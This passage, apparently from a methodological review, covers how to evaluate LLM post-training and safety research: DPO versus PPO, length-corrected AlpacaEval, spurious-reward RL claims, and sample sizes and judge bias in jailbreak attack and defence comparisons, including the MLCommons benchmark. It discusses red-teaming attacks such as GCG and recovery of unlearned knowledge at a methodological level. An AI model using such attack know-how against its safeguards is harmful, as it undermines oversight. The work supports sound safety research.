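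GPT-4's choices in that direct comparison depended on the prompt. It chose DPO 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. With the first prompt, it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results, which is reasonable because it agreed better with the human win rates.

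The dialogue experiment in the original DPO paper (Rafailov et al., 2023) had no working PPO baseline. The researchers downloaded another group's PPO model but couldn't find settings at which it beat the base Pythia 2.8B model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they used a reward model to pick the best of 128 responses. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO's weak results came from poor tuning. They added three changes to a standard PPO set-up, one after another. The table gives the share of introductory programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

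| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| DPO on the model's own programs | 34.2% |
| Standard PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| + normalised reward signal | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + gradually updated reference model | 44.4% |

DPO beats standard PPO by 16 points but loses to tuned PPO by 10, so tuning alone reverses the ranking. Tuning matters much less in dialogue, where a separate reward model scored standard PPO at 0.706 and tuned PPO at 0.718, both well above DPO's 0.611.

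DPO was also sensitive to its data and starting model. In Xu and colleagues' safety test with Llama 2 7B, 55.4% of the DPO model's responses were safe. This rose to 71.8% when they first trained the starting model on safe responses, and to 95.8% when they also removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. Several rounds of DPO on newly generated responses reached 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original starting model, and its answers were more helpful than those from any of the later DPO rounds.

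On a harder programming benchmark, a model's solve rate fell from 15.2% to zero after DPO training. That looks more like a failed training run than a fair estimate of what DPO can do.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller lead for PPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five datasets, and PPO had the higher average score each time, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

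PPO's average advantage over DPO on safety was 2.3 points, but it came from one dataset. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO scored 0.2 points higher on average. PPO may therefore limit the damage from unsafe preference data, but Ivison and colleagues give little reason to expect it to produce safer models in general.

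### Longer answers and AlpacaEval

Papers on DPO variants often measured success with AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The GPT-4 judge's verdicts depend partly on style, as do those of the judges of jailbreak responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on which prompt it received.

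To correct for length, they fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(\Delta\ell/s)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline model, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero gives a prediction of how often the tested model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

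| Model | Original win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral model trained with DPO, best of 16 answers | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Mistral model trained with KTO, a DPO variant | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 15.8% | 30.2% |

The DPO-trained model led Claude 3 Opus by about six points before the correction, with answers almost twice as long, and trailed it by ten points afterward. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

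The correction reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. The baseline model's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but Claude 2.1 still rose from 18.2% with concise answers to 30.3% with detailed ones. Some of that increase may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more useful. Dubois and colleagues assume that users want to compare models as if their answers had the same length.

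### Eight losses with the same tuning

Among DPO variants, SimPO drops the reference model from the loss and averages the log-probability over the response's tokens. ORPO's loss compares odds instead of probabilities, and the method was designed to make a separate SFT stage unnecessary.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight direct alignment algorithms using the same SFT stage and preference data. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each algorithm. The table gives win rates on Arena Hard for Llama 3.1 8B, with margins of error of about ±2 points.

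| Method | Type of loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 2.6% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% |

Even the weakest preference-training method beats SFT by 11 points. A pairwise loss depends on the gap between the two responses, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately. All four pairwise methods rank above all four pointwise ones. If the labels were assigned at random, only one of the 70 possible arrangements would put all four pairwise methods on top. The same split appeared on Mistral 7B, but results were mixed on a 3-billion-parameter model. On an easier summarisation task, seven of the eight methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6%.

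Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. That fits the Llama results, where SimPO's 2.5-point lead could be chance. But on Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena Hard and IPO 15.9%, so even pairwise methods can differ by more than the margin of error.

The common set-up also changed ORPO and ASFT, which originally had no $\beta$ and no separate SFT stage. Adding and tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate on the summarisation task by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. In a separate experiment, ORPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 14.8% in its original form and 24.1% after an SFT stage, compared with 23.4% for DPO. These results support ORPO's loss function, but not the claim that ORPO doesn't need a separate SFT stage. Without the length correction, DPO led the same comparison by 20.0% to 17.8%. Both gaps are small, but correcting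 for length can change which method a paper reports as better.

### How much tuning is enough?

DPO's settings can matter more than the choice of variant. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of about 295 Elo points between the best and worst combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ in experiments on Qwen3 4B. With a gap that size, the better model would win about 85% of direct comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model by only 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. A badly tuned DPO baseline could therefore make a new variant look much better than it is.

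The best settings didn't transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets, and they also depended on the test. For the 4B model, the learning rate with the best average score on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning was five times the best one for chat. Choosing the settings with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs didn't work well either. Equal tuning therefore requires a separate search for each method, on the model and data being used, with the same measure of success. That search needn't use the final test. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), for example, selects its DPO and PPO settings on held-out prompts and uses AlpacaEval only for the final comparison.

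Using the same settings for every method does not mean they are equally well tuned. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, and tested it on school mathematics. No alternative was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. But ORPO's average was four points higher, so the statistical test may have been too weak to confirm a real gain.

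SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, the only significant difference. But both methods used $\beta=0.1$, which has a much weaker effect in SimPO because SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, making it 100 times smaller for a 100-token response. The result is therefore good evidence against SimPO at $\beta=0.1$ but weak evidence against the method in general.

At seven billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9%. Li attributes the reversal to model size. However, a software bug had made repeated training runs identical, so the result at this size is effectively based on one run per method. SimPO's two-point lead on 1,319 questions could be due to chance.

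Papers continue to claim gains for new variants. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports a 12% relative improvement in AlpacaEval 2 win rate over AlphaDPO, another variant, on one Mistral model. It also reports beating the best result from a carefully tuned SimPO, which is a better baseline than SimPO at default settings. On one of the Llama models, however, AlphaDPO did slightly better.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

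Mathematics problems avoid the bias towards long answers because a program can check the final answer, but the score depends on how the program finds that answer in the response. Li's untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the checker required an exact format and 62.9% when it was more flexible. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO led SFT by 9.4 points under the strict rule and by about 0.6 under the flexible one.

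A similar problem affected several 2025 papers that claimed large reasoning gains from reinforcement learning with very little information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues reported that rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven such papers with official figures and standardised tests of the same models. Most of the papers had understated the untrained model's score, and in several cases the trained model scored below the official or standardised figure for the untrained one. *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of about 49%, while a standardised test gave 64.3%. The gain from random rewards shrinks to about six points when measured from 64.3%, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks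 to about 14.

These smaller gains also come from a mismatched comparison. Chandak and colleagues took the higher starting scores from other sources and did not retest the trained models, which might also have scored higher with better prompts and answer checking. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, whereas some of the papers used none. The critique therefore shows that the papers' evidence was too weak to establish the size of their gains, which may still be above zero.

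In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and Operation tests reasoning with newly defined rules.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | One training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 69.2% |
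| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 30.3% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The gains from correct rewards held on both models and on all 11 tests in the study, but most of the more surprising gains did not. Training on a single example gave Qwen about four-fifths of the full improvement on MATH-500 but made Llama slightly worse on the same test. Training only on wrong answers brought Qwen to 68.7% on MATH-500 but left it at 1.5% on SynLogic.

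Model family alone doesn't explain the pattern, because random rewards and single examples helped both models on Operation. Wu and colleagues argue that these methods work when the model can already solve many of the problems in at least one of several attempts. Contamination could also explain the mathematics results. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. But neither model could do this for Operation, so contamination can't explain the gains there.

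Qwen's starting score may again be too low. Rewarding the model only for putting its answers in the correct format brought it to 55.3% on MATH-500, close to the 57.5% from random rewards. The training algorithm may also contribute to the gain. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning, on a choice between two equally good actions, and training drifted towards the one the starting model already chose more often. If a model's most common answer is usually right, this drift could raise its score even when the reward carries no useful information.

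## What a paper should show before claiming an improvement

Chandak and colleagues could question the gains in seven papers only because somebody else had measured the same untrained models. Readers rarely have such independent measurements, so a paper has to supply the evidence for its own comparison. No published standard covers that evidence for attacks, defences, unlearning and reward models together, although several groups have proposed parts of one. The lists for each area, the wording rules and the minimum for small groups below combine those proposals with lessons from the reruns, and no organisation has adopted them.

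### Requirements for every comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that authors define what they are measuring before comparing scores. For jailbreaks, the definition covers what counts as a success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker knows and may do. One sentence can be enough: "the share of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests for which at least one of 50 responses, sampled at temperature 1, gives usable instructions." Writing such a sentence for both Generation Exploitation and GCG would have shown that the first had 392 attempts per request and the second had one.

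The requests also have to fit the definition. The comparison of 17 attacks on eight models used 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high attack success rate (ASR) on requests like these is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

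Before testing a baseline in new conditions, researchers should try to reproduce its published score under the original conditions, as Qi and colleagues did with RepNoise before shuffling its data. If they succeed and the score then drops on a new model, a bug is a less likely explanation. The baseline and the new method should get the same number of tuning runs, on data separate from the test set, and the paper should list the settings tried for each. These recommendations generalise from the reruns by Qi, Musgrave and their colleagues.

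A comparison of attacks should also report how often the unchanged request succeeds with the same number of attempts. Luo and Han included this baseline, and on Vicuna it outperformed all four attacks that use a language model to write prompts. With 80 queries per goal, the unchanged request succeeded on 98% of the goals and the best of the four attacks on 91%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the unchanged request succeeded on 9% and the best attack on 17%.

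Beyer and colleagues suggest matching budgets by fixing the effort and comparing success rates, or by fixing the success rate and comparing the effort. If the methods differ in both, a ranking is meaningful only when one method does better on every measure. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for jailbreak experiments that Beyer also worked on, counts queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations. It measures the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling responses, because most of GCG's effort goes into the search and most of Best-of-N's goes into sampling.

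Finally, authors should save every response and release as much as they safely can. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a fair comparison of judges requires them to score the same saved responses. Even the thesis behind their own study doesn't fully specify which candidate responses each judge received, which shows how easily this information gets lost. Saved responses also let a later group apply a stricter judge without rerunning the attacks. If the responses are dangerous, authors can publish the verdict for each prompt and share the text with vetted researchers.

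### How many prompts are enough?

If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.42 to 0.58, as Beyer and colleagues calculate. Comparing two methods takes more data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such a test. With one response per prompt, it becomes

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\delta^2}$$

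where $n$ is the number of prompts, $\delta$ is the gap that the authors want to detect, and $D$ is the difference between the two methods' results on a prompt. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size $\delta$.

Suppose the true success rates are 50% and 45%. If the results are independent, $\mathrm{Var}(D)=0.5\times0.5+0.45\times0.55=0.4975$, and detecting the difference takes about 1,560 prompts per method. That is about three times the size of HarmBench and more than 15 times the number of harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

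Testing both methods on the same prompts usually reduces this number, because some prompts are easy for both methods and others are hard for both. Let $a$ be the share of prompts on which only the first method succeeds and $b$ the share on which only the second does. Prompts with the same result for both add nothing to the difference, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=a+b-(a-b)^2$$

| Only the first succeeds | Only the second succeeds | Prompts needed |
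|---|---|---|
| 27.5% (unrelated results) | 22.5% | 1,560 |
| 15% | 10% | 780 |
| 10% | 5% | 460 |

All three rows have the same five-point gap. In the middle row, testing both methods on the same prompts takes 1,560 runs in total, compared with 3,120 if each method has its own prompts. At that row's level of disagreement between the methods, 100 prompts are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 13 points, and 400 prompts a gap of about seven.

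Detecting larger effects takes far fewer prompts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, tested two variants of each attack prompt, with 100 prompts per condition. In one condition on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one variant succeeded 52% of the time and the other 28%. A paired test gave $p=0.000003$, while treating the two sets of results as independent would give about 0.0005.

A difference between two rates is also easier to detect when both are near zero, because results vary less there. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) estimates that telling 0% from 10% takes roughly 80 runs per condition, compared with 450 for telling 50% from 60%. It uses a more cautious test than Miller's formula, which gives about 385 runs for the second comparison.

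Pairing also complicates a critique by Beyer and colleagues, who compared OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet using public results from the paper by Guan and colleagues. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, o1 responded acceptably to 232 and Claude to 222, according to values read off a graph. An unpaired test gave $p=0.12$, so Beyer and colleagues called the difference inconclusive. But both models answered the same prompts. If o1 did better on ten prompts and worse on none, an exact paired test gives $p=0.002$. If it did better on 20 and worse on ten, $p$ is about 0.10. Both cases produce the same totals, so settling the question would require the result for each prompt.

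#### Repeated responses and related questions

Sampling several responses per prompt reduces noise from the model's randomness. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one response to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. This applies to the average success rate per response, not to a best-of-ten score, which measures something else. Sampling more responses also doesn't make up for an unrepresentative set of prompts.

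Ten responses to each of 100 prompts are also not 1,000 independent results. Related questions cause the same problem. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions about only two invented authors. If a model tends to forget or remember a whole author at once, those 40 questions provide little more information than two questions would.

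The more methods a paper compares, the more likely it is that some difference will look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that runs paired tests and corrects for the number of comparisons. In a published ranking of nine models on about 14,000 MMLU questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were significant when tested individually but not after correction. Chandrahas had only the models' total scores and so couldn't run a paired test, which might have confirmed more of the gaps. The software can't correct for differences in test conditions.

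A simple check is to run the same method twice and compare the results as if they came from two methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, using two samples from one model. If two runs of a baseline can differ by four points, a new method's four-point lead is weak evidence of an improvement.

### Checking the judge by hand

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs of a new attack or defence by hand. On StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, for example, an automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a highly significant difference. Human labellers rated 92% and 90% as safe, which is no clear difference. The judge had understated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by less than five.

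A judge can agree well with people overall and still have this kind of bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) constructs an example in which a judge favours long answers and a new feature makes answers shorter. The judge's scores agree closely with human ratings, but they make the feature appear to have no effect. Labelling 15 random responses from each condition is enough to correct the bias and show that the feature helps.

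In its basic form, the correction adds the judge's average error on a labelled sample to its score on all $N$ responses:

$$\text{corrected ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in\text{labelled}}(h_i-J_i)$$

Here $J_i$ is the judge's verdict (1 or 0), $h_i$ is the human label and $m$ is the number of labelled responses. Suppose the judge's verdicts give an ASR of 40%. In a random sample of 100 responses, it wrongly flagged 12 and missed 4. The correction is $(4-12)/100$, or −8 points, so the corrected ASR is 32%.

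The correction also has a margin of error, in this case about ±8 points. Hand-checking 100 outputs can therefore reveal a badly biased judge, but it can't show whether a five-point gap between two methods is real. The sample must also include responses that the judge did not flag, to show how many successes it missed. If successes are rare, authors can label a larger share of the flagged responses and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

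*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a labelled sample to estimate the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that authors should not apply one model's error rates to another without justification, and that they should state which sources of randomness an interval covers, such as the choice of test questions or repeated runs of the judge.

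The choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt add further uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications, one on safety, so the true margins of error were roughly two to three times as wide. According to Messing, a small pilot is enough to estimate proper intervals.

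Another option is to use requests that are easier to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides a subset of HarmBench, called ReliableBench, for this purpose. Using such a subset reduces judging errors but also changes what the test measures. For example, a test without requests for subtle propaganda can't show whether a defence stops it.

### What each area needs in addition

A paper on a jailbreak defence should include:

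- an attack adapted to the defence, with its budget and the versions that failed;
- the undefended model's ASR under the same attack;
- over-refusal on a public set of harmless requests, for every defence in the table.

For unlearning, and for defences against fine-tuning:

- Compare forgetting at the same level of retained ability, and test that ability with written answers as well as multiple choice.
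- Try to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning on some of the removed facts and testing on others, as Deeb and Roger did.
- Include paraphrased and indirect questions.
- For a security claim, report the attacker's best result over several random seeds and learning rates, not the average.

For reward models:

- Train the old and new methods from the same base model on the same data.
- Search for overlap between the training data and the test, remove it and retrain.
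- Use the reward model for its intended purpose, whether selecting responses or training another model. If the purpose is training, name the model in training.

Papers that compare loss functions for preference training should run a separate hyperparameter search for each one. They should also test the starting model with the same prompts and answer checker as the trained model, and correct for answer length wherever a language model picks the better answer.

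### Matching the wording to the evidence

A weaker comparison can still be worth publishing if the claim is equally modest. The examples below are for an invented defence.

| Source of the baseline's score | Wording that the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from another paper | "The earlier paper reported an ASR of 19% under its own conditions." | Which method is better |
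| Rerun with default settings | "Our defence had a lower ASR than the baseline's default version on this model." | Whether tuning the baseline would close the gap |
| Rerun with equal tuning | "After 30 configurations each, ASR was 7% with our defence and 20% with the baseline on 200 prompts. The 95% interval for the gap is 6 to 20 points." | Whether the lead holds on other models or against other attacks |

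Scores copied from a common leaderboard such as RewardBench's can support a ranking of finished models, but not of training methods.

Absolute claims, such as that a model is robust or that it has lost some knowledge, need their own evidence. To support an attack success rate below 1%, a test needs about 370 prompts with no successful attacks, and even then the claim covers only the attacks tested. "Resists GCG with 500 steps" is therefore more informative than "robust". If a model scores badly on questions about viruses, a paper can say that the model no longer answers them correctly, but it should not say that the knowledge is gone unless serious attempts to recover it have failed.

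Showing that a defence causes no loss of ability is hard, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets in advance the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. Suppose a defence changes whether a model is right on 10% of exam questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but a test would still need about 1,550 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of two percentage points.

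### A minimum for small groups

A group with one graphics card can't run 30 attacks on ten models, but it can make one fair comparison. If its new jailbreak works by sampling, it could test three methods on one open model: the new attack, the strongest existing attack it has the compute to run, and the unchanged request. Sampling ten responses per method for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests gives 3,000 responses. At 500 tokens each, generating them takes about as many forward passes as running GCG with default settings on six prompts.

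Tuning adds work, so a group comparing attacks should limit itself to a few configurations per attack, such as ten, and test them on requests from another dataset. It can then score the saved responses with two public judges and check 100 outputs per method by hand. For three methods, the check takes five hours at a minute per output. Publishing the verdict for every prompt takes almost no extra work and lets the next group run a paired test.

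Baselines that need a lot of compute don't always need their full default budget. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG can reach substantial success rates with far fewer steps than usual, so a group can compare GCG with its own attack at a lower, equal budget and say so. AI agents like those Fang and colleagues used have also reduced the work of writing the code for baselines. If a group can't do a fair rerun, it can still report how much its method improves on the undefended model and leave the ranking to others.

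The same approach works for unlearning and reward models. A comparison with one tuned baseline, using the same starting model and three random seeds, supports a narrow claim better than copied scores for ten baselines. Groups can try out ideas on a benchmark's small official development set, if it has one. Beyer and colleagues want every new benchmark to include such a set, but they would still require results on the full set for a paper's main claims. They also see a risk that reviewers would start to accept development results as sufficient.

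### The MLCommons benchmark

With a shared benchmark, research groups don't each have to build their own test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) describes one of the most thoroughly documented examples. MLCommons tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts in 11 categories, both in plain form and with jailbreaks applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% without jailbreaks to 18.7% with them, a difference MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap.

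Maple and colleagues set up each attack by trying several documented configurations on about 15 separate prompts and keeping the most successful one. They still couldn't reach some of the published ASRs, and they don't say which attacks fell short or by how much. Their explanations are that papers define and judge success differently, that newer models resist old attacks better, and that attacks tuned on one model often transfer badly to others.

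This doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues' finding that most of the attacks they rebuilt came close to their published scores. Fang and colleagues used the original target models and, where feasible, the original judges, while MLCommons used its own.

The benchmark's judge is its weakest part. On a sample with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge with those rates would report at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, about twice the measured 18.7%. The labelled sample probably contained more of the difficult cases, so its error rates can't be used to correct the results. Maple and colleagues also warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

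Some of the samples are also small. With 24 prompts per category and eight models, the 1.6% baseline for violent crimes represents three unsafe responses out of 192. Maple and colleagues don't publish each model's results by category because they can't yet give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes.

They also report breaking one of their rules, which excludes any model that helped create the attacks. Qwen2.5 7B had generated prompts for one attack and helped select configurations, but it remained among the eight tested models. They estimate that removing the affected attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade. A paper that copied Qwen's score without this detail would repeat the mismatch without disclosing it.

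### Shared software and conference checklists

*AdversariaLLM* standardises the code and leaves the choice of experiment to its users. It includes 12 attacks, over-refusal tests and a companion package with 13 judges. The package warns users when their settings differ from those of the original judge. *AdversariaLLM* also saves the exact tokens sent to the model, because some chat templates insert the current date, which changes the prompt from one day to the next.

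Processing prompts of different lengths together can change a model's answers, even when the model always picks the most likely token. Few authors would think to check for this problem, which the toolbox also reduces. For Llama 3.1 8B, the toolbox produced the same 256 tokens as one-at-a-time processing in 71% of cases, compared with 19% for the standard software.

The 2025 version works mainly with open-weight models and doesn't directly support defences added around a model, which include most of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues retested. Shared code can also spread a mistake to every group that relies on it. Beyer and colleagues found, for example, that HarmBench's software often fails to filter out prompts that no user could type.

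Better tools won't help if reviewers accept papers that ignore them. Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject such papers consistently, and conferences to make the requirements explicit. NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest machine learning conferences, already have some reproducibility guidelines. Beyer and colleagues argue for mandatory guidelines written for each subfield, because researchers are less likely to take a general list seriously when parts of it don't apply to them.

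A checklist would be more useful if it required a table showing the model, number of responses, judge and tuning runs for each method, and the source of each baseline's score. A checklist that asks only for disclosure would miss some of the worst comparisons. The Generation Exploitation paper could have passed one, because it described its procedure well enough for others to find the mismatch. When a row in the table doesn't match, a reviewer can ask for a narrower claim instead of another month of experiments, so small groups could follow the rule too.

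### Do fixed benchmarks invite overfitting?

The main objection to standardisation is that developers learn to pass the test. They can train on public prompts and tune a model's responses against a public judge. R2D2 is a mild example, since it held up best against attacks that resembled the one used in its training. Authors may also use a standard set of attacks as an excuse to skip the difficult work of designing attacks tailored to their own defence.

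MLCommons responds to the first problem by keeping its attacks secret and giving the full records only to authorised auditors and researchers. This makes overfitting harder, but it also prevents most outsiders from rescoring the responses. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new test sets regularly, for example every three months. Everyone could then inspect the old prompts, but scores from different releases would no longer be directly comparable unless some models were tested on both.

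Keeping attacks secret doesn't solve the second problem, because the attacks are still fixed. MLCommons didn't adapt its attacks to the models it tested, except that it used Qwen2.5 7B to help select the attack configurations. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. These models may have been robust or may have failed to understand the disguised requests, and the judge may have misread some of the answers. The models may also have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Putting harmless requests into the same disguises would help test for this.

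The objection is strongest against benchmarks that standardise the attack. A benchmark can instead fix the target model, the attacker's access, the budget and the judge, and leave the attack open, as JailbreakBench does. Computer vision researchers did something similar after years of seeing new defences quickly broken. They agreed on how far an attacker could alter an image, and adaptive attacks became easier to compare.

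Language models have no equally simple limit, and no rule can equalise the skill of the people who design the attacks. Surviving a week of attacks by a defence's own authors is not the same test as surviving a week of attacks by an experienced rival. A fixed test with equal budgets is therefore better for ranking defences against known attacks. An adaptive attack is better for checking whether a defence provides the protection its authors claim, even when the results are too uneven to rank it against others.
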